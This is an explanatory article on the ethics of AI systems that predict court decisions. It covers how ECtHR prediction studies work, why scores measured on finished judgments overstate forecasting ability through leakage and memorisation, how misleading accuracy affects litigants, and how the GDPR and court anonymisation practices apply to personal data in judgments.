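# The ethics of AI systems that predict court decisions

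## What does it mean for an AI system to predict a court decision?

Legal judgment prediction is a research task in which a computer model takes a text about a court case and outputs the court's ruling, the charge or the sentence. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The field has grown fast, and *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years. Most of the ethical questions about it arise either because the texts describe real people and their disputes or because the outputs could reach those who judge, argue or pay for cases.

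Much of the work uses judgments from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments in a free online database, HUDOC. The judgments follow a fixed layout, so a short program can split them into sections.

### From a judgment to a prediction

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, a judgment of 29 April 2025, illustrates the process. A prisoner's wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, which he said concerned physiotherapy for an injured ankle and a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them, and the Turkish courts let the decision stand. The ECtHR examined the case under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information.

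The judgment first sets out the facts: what the prison withheld and when, what each Turkish court decided, and the Turkish law on prisoners' post. It then gives the parties' arguments, the Court's reasoning, and the ruling that Turkey had not violated Article 10. The judges accepted that checking large volumes of loose printouts could overwhelm prison staff, and noted that printouts, unlike published books, are not reviewed before they arrive.

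A machine-learning researcher treats the facts section of a judgment as the input and the ruling, "violation" or "no violation", as the label the model should predict. The researcher collects hundreds or thousands of these pairs, trains a model on most of them and holds back the rest for testing. In testing, the model receives only the facts, and the researcher counts how often its output matches the ruling.

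Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, did this with 584 cases on torture, fair trial and private life, half of them violations. They cut out the operative provisions, the part in which the Court announces its ruling, and turned the remaining text into numbers, namely how often each of the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases occurred. Their model, a linear support vector machine, gives every phrase a weight. If *x*ᵢ is the frequency of phrase *i*, *w*ᵢ its weight and *b* a constant, the model computes

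*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀₀*x*₂₀₀₀

and outputs "violation" when *s* is positive, "no violation" when it is negative. Training means choosing weights that put as many of the known cases as possible on the correct side, within limits that discourage a fit to chance details. In a second version the researchers grouped phrases into topics, and the weights there are readable. Vocabulary about states that fail to enforce their own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of the right to a fair trial; vocabulary about long prison sentences counted against a finding of inhuman treatment. At no point does the procedure apply a legal rule.

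Aletras and colleagues divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They reported an average accuracy of 79%, which drew criticism almost at once, according to *The Judge Variable* (2025). *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) moved to neural networks and about 11,500 cases. It also changed the test, training on judgments up to 2013 and testing on those from 2014 to 2018, which is closer to how anyone would use such a system.

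A large language model needs no special training on court cases. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and pastes in the facts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this way on 30 recent free-expression cases, including *Tergek*. The simplest prompt told the model it was a legal assistant "tasked with forecasting the outcome" of cases. It supplied the numbered facts and a list of precedents, and asked for an assessment of up to 1,000 words followed by a yes or no on whether there had been a violation.

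The output reads rather like a judgment. It works through whether there was an interference with the prisoner's rights, whether the interference had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary, with paragraph references throughout. It concludes that Turkey violated Article 10 because the prison had refused a whole category of paper without examining any of it, but the Court had ruled the other way. Two more detailed prompts, one with an expert's step-by-step test and one that drew on the Court's guide to Article 10, produced the same wrong answer. Unlike a word-count model, this model can give written reasons. However, Raina and colleagues caution that OpenAI does not disclose the model's internal reasoning, so a fluent assessment does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the answer.

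### Forecasting and outcome classification

The Court had already decided every case used in these experiments. GPT-5.4 received the facts of *Tergek* in the words the Court had chosen after hearing both sides. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) proposed separate names for two tasks that the literature treats as one. Forecasting is predicting a ruling that the court has not yet made, using material that exists before the ruling. Outcome classification is labelling the text of a decided case with its known outcome. Researchers can test a forecasting method on old cases if every text they give it predates the ruling.

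Few courts publish such texts, but the ECtHR publishes some. For roughly 15 to 20% of applications, it sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's account with a list of questions, often years before judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues linked these "communicated cases" to the later rulings and trained the same types of model separately on the early summaries and on the facts sections of the final judgments. The models did worse on the early summaries in four of the five years tested.

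Medvedeva and McBride argue that the two versions of the facts differ so much because facts emerge during litigation. Each side refines its account in reply to the other, witnesses depart from what they said earlier, and the court keeps only what bears on the legal rules it considers relevant. Even a facts section that looks neutral contains such choices. In *Tergek*, the Court remarks in its facts section that the prison board's decision did not address the content of the withheld pages at all. GPT-5.4's output relied on that remark, which suggested a different outcome from the actual ruling.

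Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications or lawyers' briefs, so they used the published facts as a proxy, which they called "crude". They conceded that the Court might word the facts to suit a preferred result, but argued that it mostly takes them from the national courts and that the parties seldom dispute them by this stage. That is a fair point about the Strasbourg court, but it carries much less weight for a trial court, where the parties often dispute what happened.

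A related problem is leakage, where a model's input includes information that exists only because the decision has already been made. An obvious example is a stray sentence that gives away the ruling. The list of precedents in the *Tergek* prompt is a subtler one, since Raina and colleagues state that they took it from the Court's own reasoning. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) built models that predict how much money the Court awards for suffering and other intangible harm. They left the applicants' claims, the government's reply, the Court's reasoning on compensation and the award itself out of the input, but included which articles the Court had found violated. This is suitable for predicting the award once a violation has been found, but a lawyer advising a client before judgment would also have to guess which articles the Court would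 find violated.

The main ECtHR studies line up as follows.

| Study | Cases | Text given to the model | Output | Does the text predate the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletras and colleagues | 584 | Sections of the judgment, minus the ruling | Violation or not | No |
| Chalkidis and colleagues | About 11,500 | Facts from the judgment | Violation or not; articles violated; importance of the case | No |
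| Medvedeva and colleagues | 2,773 in the largest set-up | Summaries sent to governments; facts from the judgment for comparison | Violation or not | Yes, for the summaries |
| Pu and colleagues | 14,575 | Facts, articles violated, case details, economic data | Damages in euros | No |
| Raina and colleagues | 30 | Facts and national law from the judgment, list of precedents | Violation of Article 10 or not, with reasons | No |

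The word "prediction" covers both tasks because machine learning researchers and lawyers use it differently. In machine learning, a prediction is whatever a model outputs for an example outside its training data, even if the event lies in the past. Lawyers use the word for future events. Medvedeva and McBride observe that a lawyer who wants the outcome of a decided case can read it in the judgment. By their count, only 12 of the 171 papers used data suited to forecasting. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) separates forecasting from "outcome identification" and "outcome-based judgement categorisation", both of which work on cases that a court has already decided.

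### What the systems output, and who might use them

The simplest output is whether a party wins or loses, which at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg means violation or no violation. Chalkidis and colleagues also had models pick the violated articles from a list of 66. Medvedeva and colleagues doubt that this is useful in practice, because the applicant's complaint already names the articles at stake. In criminal cases, above all Chinese ones, researchers train models to predict the charge, the relevant article of law and the prison term together. A paper by Chen and colleagues on prison terms later set off a dispute about whether such work should be published at all. Fewer studies predict damages. Besides the Strasbourg awards, Pu and colleagues list studies of damages in cases involving Brazilian airline passengers, Taiwanese fatal accidents and American jury verdicts. Models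 can also predict the vote of a single judge, which has long interested political scientists who study the US Supreme Court.

Most papers say only that their systems could help "legal professionals", a vagueness that Medvedeva and McBride criticise because each user has different reasons for wanting a prediction and different documents to hand:

- A litigant deciding whether to sue or appeal has a personal account of events and perhaps a lower court's judgment. An applicant to Strasbourg might have both only in Turkish or Polish.
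- A lawyer advising that litigant has the firm's own written submissions, which give one side of the story.
- A prosecutor could use a predicted charge or sentence when choosing what to ask for.
- An insurer could use a forecast to decide how much to set aside for a claim, and a litigation funder, which pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings, to decide whether to back one.
- A judge has the whole file. A tool that shows the judge a prediction, while leaving the decision to the judge, is decision support.
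- A scholar or human rights organisation may want to find patterns in past rulings, and for this purpose published judgments are the right material.

Everyone on the list except the scholar needs forecasts. A model tested on facts sections has been tested on a document that these users will not have when they need the prediction.

### Reoffending scores and automated judges

Judgment prediction is often discussed alongside reoffending scores, such as those that the COMPAS software produces for American courts. A reoffending score estimates whether a defendant will commit another offence, whereas a judgment prediction estimates what a court will decide. A judgment prediction is therefore checked against the court's decision, not the defendant's later conduct. If a court treats a group of people unfairly and a model reproduces the pattern, the model's predictions count as accurate.

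AI that decides cases is different again, because its output is the ruling and there is no later judgment to check it against. Medvedeva and colleagues insist on this distinction and oppose using their models, which guess from patterns of words, to make decisions in court. With language models, the boundary depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used a prompt about how a court "should decide", which invites a legal opinion. The *Tergek* prompt called for a prediction, but one reached by assessing the facts under the Court's standards. An answer to that prompt is partly a forecast of what judges will do and partly a view of what the law requires, and the two differ whenever judges rule unexpectedly.

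### A short history

Reed Lawlor suggested in 1963 that computers would one day analyse and predict judicial decisions, and thought that reliable prediction would require a scientific understanding of how law and facts affect judges. In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard applied the nearest-neighbour rule, a machine-learning method that gives a new case the outcome of the past cases most like it. According to McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, researchers applied neural networks to construction disputes in the 1990s. In 2004 a statistical model of the US Supreme Court was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for leading academics, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*. The ECtHR study of 2016 drew attention to the text of judgments. A year later Daniel Katz and colleagues forecast US Supreme Court decisions from variables that are, in principle, available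 before the Court rules. Large datasets then shaped research. CAIL2018 contains more than two million Chinese cases, and China accounts for 78 of the papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed. ILDC (2021), a collection of Indian judgments, tests explanations as well as outcomes. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) is multilingual and separates training from test cases by date. Since then researchers have increasingly turned to general-purpose language models, which anyone with an account can prompt.

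### The benefits that proponents claim

*AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016) quotes the 2016 study's lead author, Nikolaos Aletras, as saying "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers", and recommends the method for spotting patterns in cases. The study went somewhat further, proposing that the Court could "prioritise the decision process on cases where violation seems very likely" and so shorten delays that put people off applying. This would mean sorting new applications, a kind of text that the researchers had been unable to obtain.

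Chalkidis and colleagues wrote of "reducing legal costs and improving access to justice". In their account, lawyers would use predictions to estimate their chances of winning, judges would reach "more consistent and informed judgments", and human rights organisations and scholars could "scrutinize the fairness of judicial decisions" by looking for signs of bias.

Steffek (2026) makes the broadest claim in the talk *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, arguing that "the best thing we can do with AI in law" is to anticipate legal consequences. Steffek lists better dispute resolution, better contracts and an "increase in individual and societal welfare" among the gains. This reflects an old idea in legal practice, that people who can foresee what a court would do can settle, or draft a clearer contract, and stay out of court. Some senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed the use of prediction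 systems, McBride reports, although very few companies sell one.

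## How well do these systems predict decisions that have not yet been made?

Forecasting scores are much lower than those most papers report. Of the 171 studies that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, 12 were suitable, and performance in those ranged from 56% to 79%. Papers that work from finished judgments often report more than 90%, and one on French courts reports 99%. Leakage accounts for part of the gap, and the rest comes from how little anyone can know about a case before the court has heard it.

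### How the ruling gets into the facts

In an invented case, a warehouse worker claims that her employer dismissed her for reporting a safety fault, and the employer replies that she was always late. The tribunal hears the witnesses and believes the employer. The judge then writes the decision, with a facts section that records eleven late arrivals and two written warnings. The safety report gets only half a sentence because the tribunal decided it had nothing to do with the dismissal.

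A researcher later deletes the ruling and the reasoning, and gives a model the remaining facts with the label "claim fails". After thousands of such decisions, the model associates facts sections full of dates and warnings with losing claims. The association is real but of little use to the next dismissed worker, who has only her own account and perhaps the employer's reply. Leakage remains even without the ruling, because the text still reflects the judge's selection of facts.

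Tippett and colleagues, quoted by Medvedeva and McBride, describe the facts in judgments as "tailored for consistency with the decision". *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that staff at that court draft the facts section while the case is under way. They finalise it only after the Court has decided, so the outcome can still shape the text. Medvedeva's statement in *Legal technologies and their (potential) impact on legal practice* (2024) that the facts "are written after the decision is made" is therefore slightly too strong for this court.

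### Scores on texts from before the ruling

According to Medvedeva and McBride, the best model in the 2021 study that used the ECtHR's early summaries reached an F1 of 0.92 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on the summaries.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "violation" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that the model labels as such. The formula is

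F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is high only when both are high. Many papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible outcome, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Some write the score from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop from 0.92 to 0.64. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that early documents may also lack facts that the court later relied on. A model could therefore do worse on them even if judgments contained no hints of the outcome. This seriously complicates measuring leakage but makes no difference to an applicant, who has neither the hints nor the missing facts.

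Medvedeva and McBride's review gives results for several kinds of early material. Some of these results use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Material from before the ruling | Result |
|---|---|
| The ECtHR's summaries of applications | 75% accuracy in one study, 65–68% in a later one |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaint documents | 61% accuracy |
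| Lawyers' briefs | MCC of 0.48 |
| Lower courts' decisions, used to predict those of higher courts | F1 of 57% in one study, MCC of 0.37 in another |
| Expert-coded variables on US Supreme Court cases | 70% accuracy, or 74% with the oral argument added |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because the courts differ and so do the proportions of cases that each side wins. Only one study that trained on text exceeded 70% accuracy. The highest accuracy, 79%, comes from a study of asylum cases that included weather and news trends among its inputs. Such inputs may improve a forecast, but a lawyer could not use them as arguments in court.

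Medvedeva and McBride object to testing a model on finished judgments, but not to training it on them, which may even help. They think the most reliable test would be to collect documents from pending cases, record the model's predictions and wait for the courts to rule.

### How much can a few phrases give away?

Early documents are rarely available in bulk, so Watson and colleagues looked for leakage inside finished decisions. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models received a one-line description of each claim and a case summary averaging about 80 words, and had to output "win", "loss" or "other". The instructions for the summaries had been designed to keep the outcome out.

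One of the best models gave weights to three-word phrases and reached a macro-F1 of 62.3 out of 100. The researchers then used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to flag which of the 5,000 phrases in the original model's vocabulary hinted at the result. It flagged 200, including "respondents failed to". A model trained on those 200 phrases alone scored 56.1. The original model's score fell to 60.9 when the researchers hid the phrases during testing, and to 61.6 when they retrained it without them.

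Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use finished judgments if they check them for leakage. Their experiment shows that the model could make predictions without the flagged phrases, but not that it would score 61.6 on a claim form. The retrained version still read summaries of decisions that judges had already written, and removing phrases does not restore facts the judges left out. The list of phrases is also rough. On a sample of 30, DeepSeek's classification matched a law professor's only 53% of the time.

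### A Brazilian study with 99% accuracy

Bertalan and Ruiz (2022), in *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes*, collected 2,467 homicide and corruption decisions from the São Paulo state court and trained a range of models to label each one as a conviction or an acquittal. Their best neural networks exceeded 99% accuracy. In a summary under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Bertalan (2023) reported "results that exceeded 95% accuracy for most cases" and concluded that algorithms could predict outcomes "given the text written on their court decisions".

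The problem is that the input was the decision itself. Bertalan and Ruiz chose cases with clearly defined results, noting that many decisions contain no explicit terms for conviction or acquittal. They describe splitting the texts into words, dropping very common words and adding the labels, but they do not mention removing the verdict. If the verdict stayed in, a model could score close to 100% by finding the sentence in which the judge announces it. Even if the verdict was removed, the judge's reasons would still have helped the model a great deal.

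The same paper shows why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. One of the simpler networks scored 74.9% on the corruption cases. Judges had convicted in 75% of them, so a program that always answered "convicted" would have done equally well.

Scholars can still learn something from the study about how judges write. Words for offering or presenting something, for example, counted towards conviction in the corruption decisions.

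### Cues with no legal relevance

A model can also learn patterns created by how researchers assembled the data. Santosh and colleagues found several in the ECtHR dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues. Of roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were inadmissible, meaning the Court had declined to examine the complaint, for instance because the applicant had missed a deadline. The dataset labelled these cases "no violation".

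Inadmissible cases have a different layout. Their facts section usually opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and representative. In other cases, this information is in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out. That section takes up the first paragraph numbers, so the facts section in those cases starts at a higher number. A model could therefore identify many "no violation" cases from the word "represented" or from low paragraph numbers, without using any information about how the applicant was treated.

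The models relied on cues such as the word "represented" and paragraph numbers. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case that the applicant had won, the prediction flipped. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51. A model retrained without the numbers scored 83, so they were not necessary for a good score. But nobody could have told from the original score of 81 how much the first model depended on them.

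Santosh and colleagues then tried to stop the models from using irrelevant cues, which they call "deconfounding". They first used simple decision trees to find the words that best predicted the outcome. An expert on the Court marked the words without legal relevance. To these the researchers added the length of the text and the country accused. They then trained the main model alongside a second network that tried to detect the irrelevant cues in the main model's internal representation of the case. In simplified form, the main model's training minimises

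*L*(ruling) − *λ* × *L*(cue)

where *L*(ruling) is its error in predicting the ruling, *L*(cue) is the second network's error in detecting the cue, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The main model thus improves by predicting the ruling well from a representation in which the cue is hard to detect.

To see whether this worked, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. On the basic violation task, the original model's paragraphs matched the expert's choice 30% of the time and the deconfounded model's 34%, compared with 28% for paragraphs picked at random. Deconfounding hardly changed the model's macro-F1. The method helped a little, but the model still relied mostly on passages the expert considered irrelevant.

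Another of their tests shows how the choice of comparison cases affects a score. The original model received the facts and the articles the applicant had invoked, and had to pick the articles the Court found violated. It scored a macro-F1 of 68, but this included credit for not picking articles that nobody had invoked, which is easy. When the researchers counted only articles in dispute, the score fell to 59.

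### What language models have changed

Prompting a general-purpose language model avoids some of these dataset quirks, but the results on court outcomes are modest so far. In the tribunal study, DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five, against 62 for the best of the trained models. Two legal experts given the same short summaries scored about 51. Their score is weak evidence of how well lawyers predict outcomes in practice, because lawyers would normally read the file and question the client.

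*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on information closer to what a litigant has before judgment. For each of 657 Chinese civil cases, the models received the plaintiff's claims and each side's list of evidence instead of the facts the judge had found. They then predicted whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both right about 51% of the time, compared with 56% when they were given the judge's facts. Always answering "fully supported" would have been right 39% of the time.

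Using lists of the evidence, Claude predicted 58% of decisions correctly when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but 46% when both sides had submitted some. A forecast would be most useful in contested cases. Both figures may overstate how well Claude would predict undecided cases, because the evidence lists came from published judgments.

Liu and colleagues also had the models predict the facts first and then the ruling. With this method, the six models were right on an average of about 66% of claims in cases that the plaintiff won outright, but only 23% in cases that the plaintiff lost outright. A tool with this bias would encourage people to bring hopeless claims.

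GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, and later models reason much better. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested newer models on French decisions from 2020 to 2026, most of them from the Cour de cassation, one of the country's highest courts. The models received the facts without the ruling and chose among seven outcomes. Seven models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, scored between 30% and 41%, while always choosing the most common outcome would have scored 32%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, but it reached only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ovcharov did not test OpenAI's or Google's models, so these results do not establish how well the best current systems can do. Better reasoning should help where the law is difficult to apply, but it cannot supply testimony that witnesses have not yet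 given.

### Cases the model may have seen before

Another problem with testing a language model on old cases is contamination, which means that the test case, or commentary on it, may have been in the model's training data. The model may then recall the outcome even if the researcher has removed it from the prompt. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, illustrate this with programming puzzles. GPT-4 solved most of the easier puzzles published before its training data ended and failed on those published afterwards. Such a sudden drop strongly suggests memorisation, but they add that memorisation is possible even without one, because developers may keep training a model on newer material.

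Court decisions are public and widely discussed, so a model can easily absorb them in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a study of contamination in tests on past events, includes 100 recent US Supreme Court cases in which the model must predict whether the party bringing the case wins. The input gives the case name, the parties, the legal question and the background. For a well-known case, the name alone could be enough for the model to recall the result.

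How much memorization inflates scores probably depends on the task. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could pick the correct holding, the legal point that a past case established. Given only the citation, the strongest models scored well above chance, so they had clearly memorized some cases. Yet hiding case names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. This suggests that memorization has little effect on tests of legal knowledge, but it could matter more for predictions, because a model that has memorized a case's outcome can repeat it.

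Contamination mainly casts doubt on high scores. A model that scores 41% on the French decisions, which it may have seen in training, is unlikely to do much better on new ones. A score of 90% on old published cases could reflect skill, memorization or both.

A sound test of forecasting therefore needs cases decided after the model's training data end, and documents written before the ruling. The studies by Liu and colleagues, Ovcharov, and Watson and colleagues do not meet the second requirement because they took their texts from published decisions, so their scores do not establish how well current language models forecast.

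### Does the newest benchmark test forecasting?

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) describes one of the most elaborate systems yet. The system is an agent, a language model that can take steps such as running searches before it answers. Given the facts of a Chinese criminal case, it searches statutes, judicial interpretations, sentencing guidelines and earlier cases, then outputs the applicable law, the charge and the prison term. During training, the researchers compared searches that led to correct answers with searches that led to incorrect answers on the same case, and turned the differences into criteria for scoring new searches.

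The system was tested on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018 and 2,000 from CMDL, a dataset of cases with several defendants. It predicted the right charge in 79% of the CAIL2018 cases and 84% of the CMDL cases, and the right prison term in 22% and 26%. It beat the other systems in the comparison on both measures, although its lead on prison terms was small.

Medvedeva and McBride class CAIL2018 among the datasets whose facts come from finished judgments, so the CAIL2018 result is not a forecast. Yang and colleagues' own example shows why this matters. A man borrows a phone and runs off with it, and whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the owner intended when handing it over. The two sides may disagree about that before trial, but by the time a judge writes the facts, the court has settled the question, and the description is likely to reflect the answer.

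The researchers also sampled evenly across charges, so rare offences count as much as common ones and the percentages do not describe an ordinary court's workload. The system searches for earlier cases in China Judgments Online, a large public database. Unless such a search excludes the test case and everything decided after it, it can return information that nobody had before the ruling. A defendant awaiting trial usually already knows the charge but not the sentence, which the system predicts correctly about a quarter of the time.

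### What 87% accuracy tells a litigant

Even without leakage, an accuracy figure can sound more informative than it is. Suppose that a court finds a violation in 85% of the cases it decides, and that a company advertises a model with 87% accuracy. All the numbers here are invented. Over 1,000 cases, the results might look like this:

| | Court finds a violation | Court finds no violation | Total |
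|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "violation" | 820 | 100 | 920 |
| Model outputs "no violation" | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 820 + 50 = 870 cases. A card with "violation" printed on it would be right in 850.

An applicant who knows only the court's record has an 85% chance of winning. If the model predicts a violation, that chance rises to 820/920, or 89%, which will seldom change anyone's plans. If it predicts no violation, the chance falls to 30/80, or about 38%. That is a serious warning, but only 80 of every 1,000 applicants receive it, and if all 80 gave up, 30 would abandon cases they would have won. Meanwhile, 100 of the 150 applicants who lose receive a favourable prediction.

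The F1 score for the "violation" outcome also barely separates the model, at 0.93, from always predicting "violation", at 0.92. Macro-F1 separates them better, at 0.68 and 0.46, because it gives equal weight to the outcome in which applicants lose.

A litigant needs to know how often each type of prediction is right, which overall accuracy does not show. Different tables can produce the same 87%. For example, a model that predicted "no violation" only 20 times, and was right each time, would also be 87% accurate overall, and its "violation" predictions would be right 87% of the time.

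The 85% may also be the wrong starting point. It covers cases that reached a judgment, but someone deciding whether to apply could still fail at the admissibility stage. Santosh and colleagues note that single judges in Strasbourg decide most inadmissible cases, and that those decisions do not appear in the public database. If the company measured its 87% on facts taken from judgments, the model could easily do worse than the printed card when an applicant types in a personal account.

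### Why overstated accuracy is an ethical problem

Some of these systems are already available to the public. Medvedeva and McBride describe ADELE, an academic project with a website where users can enter their claims in Italian and Bulgarian value-added tax cases and receive a prediction. Its developers had not trained or tested it on claims written by users. Medvedeva and McBride fear that inflated scores will help other systems reach the market and the courts. A system could then lead someone to pursue a hopeless claim, or suggest too harsh a sentence to a judge. An overall score can also hide higher error rates for some groups of people.

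Inflated scores also affect research. A team that does the harder work of finding early documents and reports a score of 65% must compete for attention with papers that report 95%. Medvedeva and McBride argue that this discourages the careful studies the field needs most. Stating that a system is for research only does not correct an inflated score.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a system's performance in realistic tests should determine what people may use it for. They accept tools that check a legal document for common mistakes, because the document contains what the tool needs and a lawyer can ignore its suggestions. The US Social Security Administration, for example, uses software that flags draft decisions that fail to address a medical claim. Predicting a ruling is different, because the input lacks much of what will decide the case. They oppose using such predictions to make decisions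 or give final recommendations to a decision-maker.

A misleading accuracy score does the most harm to the people least able to check it. A large law firm can test a product on its own closed files before relying on it, but a person with one case and no lawyer cannot. That person may settle, sue or give up because of a score that researchers measured on a kind of text that does not exist until a case is over.

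## What personal data do court decisions contain, and can it be protected?

A court has to describe people's lives in enough detail to justify its ruling. The dispute in *Tergek* was about printouts, but the judgment also discloses a prisoner's name, that he had injured his ankle and that his wife sent him post. Other judgments contain much more sensitive information. Criminal judgments record convictions, and often a defendant's earlier offences, addictions or psychiatric history. Sexual-assault judgments describe what happened to the victim, and custody judgments describe a child's home. Asylum decisions can depend on the applicant's religion or sexuality, and discrimination claims on ethnicity.

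Civil judgments reveal details of people's finances and family lives. The 657 Chinese judgments that Liu and colleagues used include rulings on disputes over unpaid wages, inheritance, marital property and bodily injury. In one, a landlord claims 142,082 yuan from a restaurant tenant, and the evidence includes the tenant's chat messages about closing the restaurant. Some of the people mentioned in such judgments, especially witnesses and children, never chose to go to court.

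Judgments can contain a lot of personal detail. For the Text Anonymization Benchmark, 12 law students read the procedure sections of 1,268 ECtHR cases and marked every passage that could help to identify someone. They marked 11% of the text on average, according to *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024), though these sections are especially rich in names, dates and places.

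### What courts remove before they publish

The ECtHR publishes applicants' real names unless it grants a request for anonymity. American courts also usually publish the names of adult parties. Federal filing rules require lawyers to shorten social security numbers to the last four digits and children's names to initials. Anyone with an account can download most federal case files for a small fee.

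Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2016, Chinese courts publish the full names of most parties, including adult criminal defendants. For victims, witnesses, children and the parties to family or inheritance disputes, they keep the surname and replace the given name with a placeholder. They also delete home addresses, identity numbers and health information.

French and Swiss courts pseudonymise their decisions by replacing names and other direct identifiers and leaving the rest in place. French law also requires courts there to hide further identifying details when publication would endanger someone's safety or privacy. *Verantwortlichkeit und Vorgehen von sekundären Entscheiddatenbanken* (Kettiger, 2024) quotes a Swiss rule that covers the names of individuals, but in principle not those of their lawyers, the lower courts, public authorities or towns. The rule calls for special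 care with victims of sexual offences and with young people. Courts must also keep the ruling intelligible, but they need not prevent someone who already knows the case from recognising a party.

German courts have no uniform rule for anonymizing decisions, and a single decision may mix several techniques. Dutch courts replace the names of private litigants with neutral terms such as "plaintiff" and "defendant", according to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025). When a researcher combines data from several countries, people in similar situations are therefore protected to very different degrees.

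### Open justice and the case for privacy

Courts publish judgments so that people can learn what the law is and check how judges apply it. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) explain in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* that German courts derive a duty to publish from democracy and the rule of law. Many researchers conclude that public judgments are fair to reuse. Santosh and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their ECtHR data contain real names, but consider that their work does no harm beyond what the Court's own publication may already cause.

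Critics reply that publicity used to have practical limits. A curious neighbour had to know that an old case existed, visit the right courthouse and ask for the paper file. The US Supreme Court relied on such limits in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record even though the individual entries were public somewhere. Grob (2024), in *Anonymisierung von Urteilen in Sekundärdatenbanken*, warns that putting judgments online lets more people reach them and makes them easier to link with other data. Deuber and colleagues add that bulk collections make it possible to profile the people and companies in them. For example, a landlord could quickly search a million judgments for an applicant's name.

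The argument from open justice supports reading, copying and analysing judgments, because nobody can look for patterns in a court's work without a large number of its decisions. It gives much weaker support for keeping litigants' names in the copies. Judgments are made public so that people can scrutinise the court, and there is no legitimate reason to give a model that predicts rulings from facts the name of the person who was dismissed or assaulted. Some research does need names, such as a study of companies that repeatedly appear as defendants, but researchers can justify that need case by case.

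Privacy rules can also protect courts from scrutiny, intentionally or not. According to *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, public databases contain about 3.5% of German civil and administrative decisions from 2023 and 2024, and about 1.3% of the regional courts' civil decisions. Bitkom's members would profit from more data, but the information commissioners' working group AKIF (2026) also considers the effort of anonymising and preparing decisions a likely reason so few are published. With so few available, outsiders can hardly tell whether a German court treats similar cases alike.

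### What the GDPR asks of a researcher

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. It applies to a university in Munich or Paris that downloads court decisions about identifiable people, even if the court has already published them online or the decisions come from outside the EU. The researcher first needs a general legal ground for using personal data, such as a task in the public interest. Three other GDPR articles also matter for case texts.

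Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and a few other sensitive matters, unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but it fits case texts badly because the court published them and many of the people described had no say. The exception for scientific research fits better, but it requires an EU or national law that allows the research and protects the people concerned.

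Article 10 of the GDPR covers data about criminal convictions and offences. A private body may use such data only if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, and only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that information about a prosecution falls under these rules even if the trial did not end in a conviction, so a dataset of acquittals needs the same safeguards as a dataset of convictions.

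Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to take technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, to keep personal data to the minimum they need. If a project can reach its aim with data that no longer identify anyone, it must use such data. If these safeguards are in place, national law may limit people's rights to see, correct or object to the use of their data where those rights would seriously impair the research. Under this article, researchers who want to keep names in data for judgment prediction must show why the names are necessary, and it is not enough that the court published them.

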